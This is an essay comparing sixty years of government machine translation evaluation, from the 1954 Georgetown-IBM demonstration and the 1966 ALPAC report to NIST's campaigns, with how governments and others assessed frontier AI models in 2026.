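# Sixty years of government machine translation evaluation and its lessons for assessing frontier AI models

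## Who evaluated machine translation, and who evaluates frontier models

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text or speech from one human language into another. Governments have paid for research on it since the 1950s because their armies, intelligence services and administrations have far more foreign text than their translators can read. Having paid for it, they needed to find out whether the machines worked. Officials now have a similar problem with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which private companies build. Officials want capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and safety evaluations, which test whether it could cause, or tends to cause, serious harm.

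The first translation systems followed rules written by linguists, who compiled a bilingual dictionary and wrote instructions for choosing among a word's senses and ordering the output. Around 1990, researchers at IBM tried statistical machine translation, in which a program learns from large collections of human translations how likely one word or phrase is to translate another, then searches for the most probable sentence. In the mid-2010s, neural networks replaced the statistical systems. They turn the source sentence into numbers and generate the translation from those numbers piece by piece. General language models learn from text of every kind, and translation is one of their many abilities. Koehn (2025) writes in *20 Years of WMT* that they began to rival dedicated neural systems in 2023. By 2025 they made up essentially all the entries at WMT, an annual evaluation campaign in which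 many teams run their systems on the same data under the same rules. Koehn also traces key parts of today's language models back to translation research, including the transformer, the network design that nearly all of them use.

People have tried to measure translation quality for almost as long as machine translation has existed. The Machine Translation Archive's *Index to evaluation measures* lists a 1955 test by Balth van der Pol under back translation (translating a text into another language and back again), and a 1956 paper by George Miller and J. G. Beebe-Center on psychological methods for judging translations.

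### Four jobs for an evaluation

A sponsor can use an evaluation to decide on funding, guide research, compare systems, or permit use. These purposes call for rather different tests.

To decide on funding, a sponsor has to know how good the output is today and what human translators would cost, and predict whether more research would improve the output much. To guide research, a team needs a quick, cheap test that it can run after every change to its system and that is detailed enough to show which faults to work on. Comparing systems requires identical data and conditions, and only the ranking matters. Approving a system for use depends on its absolute quality in a particular setting. An intelligence analyst sorting captured letters to find the few that a human should translate can use output that would be useless for a treaty, and even the best system in a competition may not be good enough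 for the treaty.

The table lists the main sponsors and the main job each wanted done. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department, ran most of the American tests from 2001 on. The table uses NIST's dates for GALE and BOLT. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was called ARPA for a few years in the 1990s.

| Years | Sponsor or programme | What the sponsor did | Chief job of the evaluation |
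|---|---|---|---|
| 1964–1966 | US Department of Defense, National Science Foundation and Central Intelligence Agency | Asked a committee to review the research they were funding | Decide on funding |
| From 1976 | European Commission | Adapted Systran, a rule-based commercial system, for its own staff and had it tested | Permit use |
| Around 1992 | JEIDA, the Japan Electronic Industry Development Association | Drew up criteria for rating commercial systems | Compare systems |
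| 1992–1994 | ARPA's machine translation programme | Tested the research systems it funded beside commercial ones | Compare systems, guide research |
| About 2000–2005 | DARPA's TIDES | Funded work on finding and translating foreign news, with regular tests from 2001 | Guide research |
| 2001–2015 | NIST's open evaluations (OpenMT) | Gave the same translation tasks to all teams that wished to take part | Guide research, compare systems |
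| 2006–2011 | DARPA's GALE | Funded translation of speech and text, and extraction of information from it | Decide on funding |
| 2011–2015 | DARPA's BOLT | Extended the work to chat, messaging and conversation | Guide research |

The three American agencies had a question about funding, and the committee's 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, led to deep cuts. The European Commission employed translators and had documents waiting for them, so it needed to know whether its staff could usefully read or correct Systran's output. JEIDA, an industry association rather than a ministry, served buyers and makers of commercial systems. ARPA perhaps had the most difficult comparison to make, because the three research systems it was funding worked on different principles and translated from different languages.

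The open evaluations began in 2001 as part of TIDES (Translingual Information Detection, Extraction and Summarization), and NIST took over their direction from 2006, according to *NIST 2012 Open Machine Translation (OpenMT) Evaluation*, published by the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), which supplied much of the text. NIST (2015) described its part as defining the tasks and working with the data providers. NIST's *Open Machine Translation Evaluation* (2010) gives the purpose as helping to direct research and calibrating what the technology could do. That purpose involves no pass mark, and a team that came last lost only standing. *Evaluation Campaigns*, a survey page on statistical translation, describes the competitions as the force driving the development of such systems, and puts DARPA's Arabic–English and Chinese–English contests first among them. The last regular round took place in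 2012, and the latest of any kind was a differently designed "Challenge" in 2015, although NIST still lists OpenMT among its current activities.

In the GALE programme, DARPA set its teams go/no-go targets, which were scores a team had to reach to keep its funding. DARPA could thus use its tests to guide research in one programme and to decide funding in the next.

The main purpose of these large American programmes was never to decide whether a system could be used, but smaller military projects came closer to that. Under TRANSTAC (2006–2010), DARPA set out to develop and field speech translators for soldiers and Marines to use with civilians. NIST tested the complete devices, and also the speech recogniser, the translator and the synthetic voice separately. For MFLTS, a US Army translation programme, NIST chaired a group that was to develop a new metric based on the Interagency Language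 Roundtable scale, which US agencies use to rate people's language skills. With such a metric, an officer who knew what level of human linguist a task required could, in principle, interpret a machine's score in the same terms.

### Reliability and construct validity

Any of these tests can fail in two separate ways. One is by being unreliable, which means that repeated measurements do not agree with each other. Suppose two bilingual judges rate a machine-translated paragraph from 1 to 5 for adequacy, which is how much of the original's meaning a translation conveys. One judge gives it a 4 and the other a 2, and a month later the first judge gives the same paragraph a 3. A single rating on this scale is then very weak evidence of the paragraph's adequacy.

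If individual ratings have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *n* independent ratings has a standard error of *s*/√*n*, so the sponsor must pay for four times as many ratings to halve the error. With a standard deviation of one point and 100 independent ratings per system, each system's average has a standard error of about 0.1, and the difference between two systems has one of about 0.14. A gap of half a point between them is then very probably real, but a gap of a tenth of a point could easily be luck.

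The other requirement is construct validity, which means that the test must measure what its users say it measures. Suppose a source sentence means "the minister denied that he had met the ambassador", and a system translates it as "The minister confirmed that he had met the ambassador." Judges who see only the English rate it for fluency, which is how far a translation reads like normal text, whatever its accuracy. They all give it a 5, so their agreement is perfect, and the score is correct as a measure of fluency. But it would be an error to report the score as a measure of translation quality, and adding more judges would not correct that error.

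The fault in the example lies in how the score is used. The four jobs have to be kept apart because the same test can be sound for one and misleading for another. Suppose a panel consistently scores every system one point too high. It still ranks the systems correctly, so it works well enough for a comparison. But if an agency permits the use of any system that averages 4 or more, the same panel will let through systems that deserve a 3.

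### Who assesses frontier models in late 2026

The developers do the most testing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google evaluate a model during training and again before release, and publish some of the results. They use these tests both to guide research and to decide whether a model can be released, so each company judges a model it stands to gain from approving. The US government has so far largely accepted this. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. Government funding decisions dominated translation evaluation in 1966 and again under GALE, but they mostly play no part in evaluating frontier models, because private investors pay for the models.

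The US government's evaluator is NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and took its present name in 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, so the name does not limit the centre to testing future systems. NIST assigns it to run unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to compare American systems with those of adversaries. It makes voluntary agreements with developers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that it also has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment. The White House finalised that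 framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

The centre's position is unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and has no permanent director. ABC News also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on particular systems, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will now bias or suppress the results, while others expect the move to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre still works on methods in public. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with an AI system than without it.

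Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by its directors, still used the current name at the end of November. The institute tests models before release, though it has no legal power to demand them, and studies ways to reduce the risks it finds. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an opinion article friendly to the institute, credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. In one set of cyber tests, the institute found that two recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it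 had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Unlike the American and British bodies, it has the legal power to demand information from developers and evaluate their models, and the Commission can fine them. The Commission, which earlier tested a translation system for its own staff, now regulates models that others sell.

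Outside government and the companies, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own and what dangers might follow, while the research group Epoch AI runs capability tests and tracks trends in the field. Neither can permit or forbid anything, but developers and officials may use their comparisons and estimates. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) named METR among the organisations with which its centre had research or data-sharing agreements.

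### NIST in both histories

NIST is the most direct institutional link between the two periods. The Information Access Division of its Information Technology Laboratory ran the agency's 2008 translation evaluation (NIST, 2007). In the March 2026 briefing, the chief of the same division presented the laboratory's work on AI, which includes evaluations of systems that generate text, images, video and code.

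In July 2026 the laboratory also opened the AI Technology Evaluation, which closely resembles the old translation campaigns. It offers common data, common metrics and neutral third-party scoring, and a public leaderboard will show the uncertainty of each result (NIST, 2026). The main change is that developers now submit the model to NIST, which runs it on data that they never see. In the translation evaluations NIST sent out the source text, and teams ran their own systems and returned the output. The programme is small so far. It started with results from one model on three tests, whose subjects are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*).

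According to the March briefing, CAISI, which is also part of NIST, has agreements that give it access to models before and after deployment, and it shares its results with the developers in confidence. NIST therefore still uses open competition to compare systems and guide research, but it tests the most dangerous capabilities with a procedure that its translation evaluators never used.

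## The 1954 demonstration and the 1966 review that cut funding

American agencies began spending heavily on machine translation after a public demonstration in 1954, and most of that spending ended after a committee reviewed the results in 1966. The committee judged the later systems partly by comparing their output with sentences from the demonstration.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York translated Russian sentences into English in front of reporters. The operator who entered the sentences knew no Russian. The idea came from Leon Dostert, who had set up the interpreting service at the Nuremberg trials and now directed Georgetown University's Institute of Languages and Linguistics. He went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and left believing that a small working experiment would achieve more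 than further theory. IBM supplied one of its 701 computers and a programmer, Peter Sheridan. Paul Garvin, a linguist at Georgetown, worked out the dictionary and the rules.

*The first public demonstration of machine translation*, by the historian Hutchins, reconstructs the system from Garvin's and Sheridan's accounts. It had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries. Some entries were only stems or endings, so newspaper reports of "250 words" overstated the dictionary's size. Each Russian entry had one or two English equivalents, plus numerical codes that determined which neighbouring entry the program checked before choosing an equivalent or changing the word order. The stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code made the program check the next entry, and if that was the ending *-a*, a code there selected "angle". The program therefore translated *ugla* as "angle" and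 *uglya* as "coal".

The program did not recognise parts of speech, and some of its correct translations depended on rules that would fail in other sentences. It translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes", depending on a code attached to the word just before it. In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, that word was "compounds", so Garvin gave it the code for "constitutes", although the subject of the verb was "science". The program would therefore have mistranslated a sentence in which "compounds" came just before the verb but the verb meant "appears".

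Garvin also kept the sentences simple. They included no negatives, questions or compound sentences, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Russian has no articles, so the system produced "the" or "an" only where one of the chosen sentences required it.

IBM's press release mentioned more than 60 sentences. Hutchins has recovered 65, or 61 if minor variants count once. Most were short statements about chemistry built on a few patterns. The system had some generality here, since a larger dictionary would have let it translate more sentences with the same patterns. The others, on subjects such as politics, law and military affairs, depended on codes that Garvin had written for those particular sentences. Newspapers mostly quoted this second group, which included "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions," because their readers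 could judge the English more easily.

Dostert forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating important kinds of text in several languages. He told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a special translating computer within three to five years. But Dostert also compared the experiment to the Wright brothers' first flights at Kitty Hawk, and said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. Newspapers reported the small size of the vocabulary along with the forecasts, but reporters could not see how closely Garvin had fitted the sentences and the rules to each other, which mattered more than the size.

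The demonstration succeeded in winning funding. Through the National Science Foundation, the Central Intelligence Agency gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. Other groups started work on machine translation at American universities, in Europe and in the Soviet Union. But the Georgetown researchers abandoned the 1954 coding after studying it for a few months.

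### What the committee counted

Ten years after the demonstration, the three agencies funding this research asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members were former machine translation researchers who, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), had become disillusioned with the field's progress.

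*Language and Machines* (1966), the report of a National Academy of Sciences committee, gives two possible reasons for funding such research. The work might be good science with some relevance to an agency's mission, or it might clearly promise to cut costs, improve performance or meet an operational need. The committee decided that most of the money had gone into machine translation for practical reasons, and it judged the field on those terms.

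The agencies had spent about $20 million on the research in ten years, roughly a year and a half of all federal spending on translation, which the committee estimated at $13 million a year. Even a perfect, free machine could not have saved the government more than that $13 million a year. Both figures are rough. The committee reached $13 million by adding amounts from different fiscal years. Hutchins points out that the $20 million includes three conferences, linguistic research with little connection to translation, ALPAC's own budget of $59,000 and a good deal of Air Force money for computer equipment. He thinks American research on machine translation may really have received $12 million or $13 million, though he concedes that the return was still poor.

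The committee then looked for a shortage of translators and could not find one. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), a federal office that sent work out to part-time specialists, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. More than 500 translators had registered at the Washington employment office. Forty-five research information centres, most of them governmental, had told Congress that a lack of translators limited their work, so the committee wrote to them all to ask why. Of the 25 that replied, nine clearly confirmed the problem. Seven of those blamed a lack of authorised posts, and only one blamed a lack of qualified people. No intelligence organisation the committee met was asking for more money for human translation. Some witnesses said the real shortage was of analysts to read existing translations.

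The committee also examined whether machines might at least be cheaper, comparing the costs of the main operational service with those of three human alternatives. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division ran this service, in which people corrected the computer's output before it went to readers, a step called post-editing.

| Method | Price per 1,000 words | Words counted | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
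| Air Force staff translators | $40 | Russian | Left out |
| Air Force machine translation with post-editing | $36 | Russian | Left out, as was the cost of equipment |
| Outside contractors | $33 | Russian | Contractor's overhead included |
| JPRS | $16 | English | Included |

The last row gives the JPRS price per 1,000 English words. A Russian text grows by about 35% in English, so the price is equivalent to $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words. The committee made this conversion in one appendix, but in another it wrote that JPRS could do the Air Force's work for less than half the price, when the converted figure was 60% of the Air Force's. JPRS was still cheaper than the machine, which cost more than $36 once overhead and equipment are counted. JPRS was also faster, promising 50 pages in 15 days when the average document spent 109 days in the Air Force system, and expert readers preferred its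 translations.

Giving readers unedited output would have cost much less, at $7.63 per 1,000 Russian words, but they had to be able to use it. The American Institutes for Research had tested this in 1965 by giving readers different English versions of the same Russian documents. In physics, readers of unedited machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. With post-edited output, the three gaps were 3%, 11% and 13%. In the earth sciences, comprehension was 25% lower with unedited output and still 23% lower after post-editing, which suggests that the editors had improved the text less than they or their employers thought.

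From prices and reading times the committee built a small formula for the money that raw output would save on every 1,000 words. In slightly simplified notation it is

*S* = *H* − *M* − *N* × *W* × *d*

where *H* and *M* are the costs of human and machine translation, *N* is the number of readers, *W* is a reader's hourly cost and *d* is the extra time each reader needs. The committee took $21.60 for *H*, $7.63 for *M*, $10 for *W* and 0.08 hours for *d*. The saving is then $13.97 minus 80 cents per reader, and it disappears between the 17th and 18th reader. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations. At 175 readers, raw output would have wasted about $126 per 1,000 words.

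This approach is sensible, but the result depends heavily on *d*. The committee assumed that raw output doubled reading time, based on a rating experiment by its member John Carroll, but the comprehension tests had found readers only 21% slower. Using the smaller figure raises the break-even point from 17 readers to somewhere between 65 and 85, depending on whether "21% slower" refers to time or to speed. There may also have been fewer readers than copies. The committee itself worried about translations that nobody read, and if only a third of the 175 copies had found a reader, raw output would have been cheaper under the 21% figure. But the formula leaves out misunderstanding, which the comprehension tests had shown to be common.

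The committee also let its readers look at the output. It printed passages from four systems, all translating the same Russian article on space biology. One program listed alternative meanings and left the choice to the reader ("conducted on various/different cosmic aircraft"). Another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", and a third called guinea pigs "maritime piglets". After these the committee printed 11 sentences that it attributed to the 1954 demonstration, such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine", and remarked that the older samples were the more readable. (Hutchins found none of the 11 in reports from the time, and suggests that they may come from a later showing of the same system.)

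The older samples are more readable because Garvin had chosen what the machine would translate. The committee knew this, and described the 1954 text as "simple, or selected" and the early results as "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins's complaint that the committee failed to acknowledge how artificial the demonstration was therefore seems a little harsh. His objection to the comparison is sound, though, because two of the four later systems were still prototypes and all four were translating text for which nobody had prepared their dictionaries. Printing the two sets together showed sponsors how the demonstration had misled them, but not whether machine translation had improved in ten years. To test that, someone would have had to give the 1954 program the article on space biology, most of whose words were not in its dictionary, or give the newer programs the sentence about dynamite.

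### How the verdict held up

The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It based this conclusion on three claims, some of which have held up better than others: that the output was poor, that the government's need for translation was small and already met, and that success was "very unlikely" soon.

Hardly anyone disputes that the output was poor. The committee had the samples, the reading tests and Georgetown's own experience in 1962, when the project had to post-edit its output and the result took longer and cost more than ordinary translation. But poor output still had uses. A reader who understood a machine-translated physics paper 10% less accurately could probably still tell whether it deserved a proper translation. One of the four samples, which contained many untranslated Russian words, came from a company founded by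 Peter Toma, a former member of the Georgetown project. Hutchins presumes that the program behind it was a forerunner of Systran. The US Air Force adopted Systran for Russian in 1970, and the European Commission followed in 1976. So a fair sample of the output in 1964 was a bad guide to what customers would accept from the same line of work some ten years later.

The committee's claim about demand has held up worst. It was probably correct for the American government's spending, which was what the committee had measured and which went chiefly on putting Russian science into English. Hutchins criticises the committee for ignoring commerce, industry and every other pair of languages. An American physicist could find most of the world's physics in English, so his needs were a poor guide to those of an official in a European institution with several working languages. Requests for one set of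 free translations, which the government bought abroad with surplus foreign currency, ran at five times the supply, but the committee replied that demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable. That is a good reason not to hire five times as many translators, but a much weaker one for ignoring a machine that might make additional translations almost free. People now use free machine translation every day for web pages and messages that they would never have paid a person to translate.

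The forecast is harder to judge, partly because it affected the outcome. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and a prediction of failure is more likely to come true when the sponsors act on it. The cuts were more gradual than is often said. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, Georgetown had received nothing after 1963, and work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Research also continued in Europe and Japan without producing a machine that could translate general scientific text into accurate English unaided. The statistical methods that eventually changed the field needed large collections of translated text in electronic form and far more computing power than anyone had in 1966. The committee was therefore most likely right that success was not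 near, even if funding had continued.

Its evidence did not support a stronger conclusion, because bad output in 1964 showed that the methods of 1964 did not work but gave no information about untried methods. Victor Yngve, who led the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this distinction in a letter to Pierce. He agreed that machine translation was useless at the time without post-editing. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be practical, but thought it "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the necessary knowledge. The committee quoted him and did not really disagree, but the public took the report to mean that machine translation was hopeless.

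ALPAC recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science. In a later statement, Pierce suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on this, more than the average of $2 million a year that agencies had been spending on machine translation and related work. He wrote the statement because some people feared that the report, read alone, would end support for the whole subject. The committee also wanted funding for practical improvements to translation, and the first item on its list was better methods of evaluation. It was impressed by a West German military agency where a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small trial there, translators without the glossary took on average 66% longer than those with it.

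There is a good case for the committee. Hutchins himself acknowledges that the quality was bad, the spending was hard to justify, and translators needed better tools. The committee also compared the machine with the best available alternative, which sponsors of a new technology often neglect to do. The report was sound advice to three agencies on what to buy in 1966, but as a judgement of what the research might be worth in 1986, it rested on one country's needs and a sample of unfinished programs.

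### Selected successes today

Developers of frontier models also publicise selected successes, which differ in what they prove. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a daily collection of AI news, includes two from the same day in October. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft announced that the company's Diagnostic Orchestrator outperforms doctors on difficult diagnostic cases. OpenAI reported that a security researcher had used its model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, before attackers did.

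The medical result comes from a selection of hard cases. Doing better than doctors on these is a considerable ability, but most patients in an ordinary clinic have common complaints, and a system that is good at recognising rare diseases might order too many tests for people with a cold. A hospital deciding whether to use the tool would need results from its own mix of patients.

The PHP flaw is also a selected success, since a company has little reason to publicise searches that find nothing. But unlike Garvin's codes, which he wrote to suit his sentences, PHP was not written to suit the model. The flaw was real, and one such discovery proves that a person working with the model can find one. It doesn't show how often the method works, what it costs or how much the researcher contributed. For a safety evaluation, the fact that a model can help to find a critical flaw may already matter a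 great deal, but a company choosing a tool to check its software would want to know the failure rate.

### What test results imply about the future

Two publications of 10 November 2026 present very different expectations based on the current evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to take over AI research within about a year. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect the pace at which AI changes society to depend more on people and organisations than on progress in AI's abilities.

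The forecasters have revised their dates several times. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, they considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. He moved that date to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

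These forecasts relied on METR's measurements of time horizon, which is roughly the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this approach had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite score would be enough. This is a problem of construct validity, because forecasters can't use a rising score to date a milestone unless they know which score corresponds to it. The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, which is closer to what it wants to predict.

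In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) went further. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The update converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. It extended recent trends in several ways and mostly arrived at dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for a "superhuman AI researcher". At that point, a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably come in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

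This is a much better kind of forecast than Dostert's because it states its probabilities and its condition, and it extends a measured rate, whereas he had a single staged event. But the authors report that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a speed-up of that size by November less than a 4% chance. They looked for the reason and reached no firm conclusion. When a measurement is so far from what a model predicted, either the measurement is too high or the model is wrong about how progress works. If the model is wrong, its next forecast deserves less trust too. The different extrapolations are also less independent than they look, because some rely on companies' own reports of how much AI helps them, which the authors say may be too optimistic. METR's range is also wide. At its lower end, if AI still accounted for 80% of the acceleration, the AI-driven speed-up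 would be only about 1.2 times.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and list the prospects for self-improving AI among the things about which society needs evidence. They do not repeat ALPAC's inference from present failure. They argue that a test shows what a model can do, but society changes only when people reorganise their work around it, which takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Both technologies were transformative and still, in their sense, normal.

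The two positions are partly compatible. A company could have superhuman AI researchers in 2027 while hospitals and ministries changed slowly for another decade. The positions conflict over whether a sufficiently capable AI would remove the obstacles that slow everyone else down. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that superintelligence will simply remove them "technological determinism".

The Air Force's translation service gives some support to each side. Preparing the Russian text for the computer accounted for only 11% of the cost, while post-editing took 31% and assembling the final document, with its figures and equations, took 40%. A faster computer would have changed very little, as Kapoor and colleagues might expect. A much better translation program would have removed the post-editing, but not the 40% spent on assembly. The forecasters can be right about 2027 only if most of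 the human work in AI research is like post-editing and disappears once the machine is good enough. ALPAC made a bottleneck argument too, that there were too few analysts to read more translations. This was true of the offices it visited, but ALPAC overlooked the readers elsewhere who would turn up when translation became cheap.

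## Human judges and the scales they used

The committee took its figure for reading time from an experiment by John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist who wanted to find out whether people could rate translations consistently enough for their ratings to serve as a standard measure. In *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, Carroll (1966) argued that any such measure had to rest on human judgement. He warned that a mechanical measure might be circular, because developers could build it into their systems.

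### Carroll's experiment

Carroll used four passages from *Machine and Thought*, a Russian book on cybernetics, each in six English translations, three by people and three by different computer programs. One of the human translations had been published and was supposed to be careful, while translators had dictated the other two quickly. Carroll first planned to use the published translation as the standard of accuracy, but he found parts of it questionable and possibly misleading, so two members of Harvard's Slavic department made a new translation.

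Carroll picked 36 sentences at random from each passage, 144 in all. No rater could see the same sentence twice, because someone who had already read a good translation would find a bad one easier to follow. He therefore made six sets of the 144 sentences, each with a different mixture of the six translations, and gave each set to three raters who knew no Russian and three who did. The 18 without Russian were Harvard science students with very high verbal scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. The 18 Russian readers were mostly graduate students and teachers of Russian, and several were professional translators.

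After an hour's practice, each rater worked through the set in three sessions of about 90 minutes. Raters first saw only the translated sentences, one to a page, and scored each from 1 to 9 for intelligibility while timing themselves with a stopwatch. They then went through the same sentences again with a second version printed below each. Raters who knew no Russian saw the new Harvard translation, and the others saw the Russian original. They scored the second version for "informativeness", meaning how much it added to or corrected what they had understood from the first. A high score is therefore bad for the translation, and a second version that reversed what the rater had understood would score 9.

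Carroll built the intelligibility scale by sorting about 200 sentences into nine piles that seemed evenly spaced in intelligibility, then writing a description of each pile. A sentence rated 9 "reads like ordinary text". A reader could get the general idea of a sentence rated 5 "only after considerable study", and no amount of study would help with a sentence rated 1. He made the informativeness scale in a similar way. With these descriptions, different raters should understand a 5 in roughly the same way, which they would not with a bare number.

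One sentence shows how the two scales worked. The Harvard translation reads "However, by no means every machine may be called an automaton." The table gives four of the six other versions, each with its average scores from the three raters who saw it and knew no Russian.

| Translator | Version | Intelligibility | Informativeness of the Harvard version | Seconds to read and rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
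| Human, published | "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton" | 8.33 | 5.67 | 4.33 |
| Human, quick | "However, it is not every machine that is referred to as an automatic machine" | 8.67 | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| Machine, program B | "However far not each machine is called an automatic device" | 7.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 |
| Machine, program C | "... far/far not each machine is called by the automatic/slot mach. machine" | 2.67 | 7.33 | 26.67 |

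The published translation is in good English but wrongly states that no machine comes close to being an automaton. Raters found it very clear until they saw the correct meaning. Program B produced worse English but kept the meaning, and program C printed alternative words for the reader to choose from.

In an appendix to the committee's report, Carroll gave the average intelligibility scores from raters who didn't know Russian. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Every human translation was significantly better than every machine translation, although some individual machine sentences outscored some human ones. The published translation was not significantly better than one of the quick human translations.

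Raters took about twice as long on machine-translated sentences as on human-translated ones. But their times included choosing a score, and they had no surrounding text to help them. Someone reading a whole article for its content might lose much less time, which may partly explain why the 1965 comprehension tests found a much smaller delay.

Carroll calculated that 36 sentences with three ratings each would give an average with a standard error of about 0.17. That was easily small enough to distinguish the worst human translation from the best machine one, which were 1.64 apart. Rating 108 different sentences once each would have given a more precise average with the same number of ratings. Extra raters reduce only the error from disagreement between raters, while extra sentences also reduce the error from happening to pick easy or hard ones. By Carroll's own estimates of these two errors,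 the change would have cut the standard error by a fifth or more.

The raters without Russian agreed with each other slightly better than the Russian readers did, typically differing by about 1.2 points on the intelligibility scale rather than 1.3. They also had an easier task, because they compared English with English. The result was convenient for later sponsors, since people who know only English are plentiful and cheap to hire. But such raters can't notice errors in the translation they use as the standard, and Carroll never had the Russian readers check the Harvard version.

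Two of his other decisions mattered later. He showed the sentences out of context and in random order, on the grounds that a translation should at least convey the core meaning of each sentence on its own. A translator may legitimately rely on the context to supply a pronoun's gender or leave something unsaid, but he expected such cases to balance out. He also concluded that intelligibility ratings alone would do for practical purposes, because the averages on his two scales were almost perfectly correlated. As a precaution against an especially unfaithful translator he still advised collecting both, and checking whether the two scores added up to about 10. (The published version of the sentence above scores 14.)

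Both decisions were reasonable for the machine translations of 1966. A program that got the meaning wrong usually also wrote bad English, and the errors were usually visible within a single sentence. Carroll wrote that his method would surely distinguish human from machine translation "for a long time to come", and it did so for roughly fifty years.

Rating scales became the usual instrument. Van Slype (1979), in *Critical Study of Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Machine Translation*, reviewed the field for the European Commission, which was planning a successor to Systran. He listed scales with from 2 to 100 points, along with comprehension questionnaires and tests in which readers filled in missing words. For the Commission's purposes, he judged rating the most effective way to measure intelligibility and fidelity, and he wanted ratings every time the Commission received a new version.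 Only a survey of users could show whether they would accept the output, but he reserved surveys for major decisions because of their cost.

### What ARPA tried and abandoned

Unlike Carroll, ARPA's evaluators had to compare systems that translated from different languages. IBM's Candide translated French using statistical methods. Pangloss, built by three universities, translated Spanish using grammar and stored knowledge. Dragon Systems' Lingstat translated Japanese using a combination of statistics and linguistics. In *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, White, O'Connell and Carlson describe how the evaluators tried to make the systems' results comparable in the first round of tests, in 1992.

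The evaluators started with 12 English articles about mergers from the *Wall Street Journal*. Professional translators translated these into French, Spanish and Japanese, and the systems translated them back into English. Twelve people then answered multiple-choice questions about the articles, each reading every article once and every system's output once. The systems' scores should have been comparable because they all used the same 12 articles, but when a reader gave a wrong answer, nobody could tell whether the machine had lost the information or the professional translator had already altered it. ARPA kept the questions but dropped the back-translation, and from then on used texts originally written in the foreign language.

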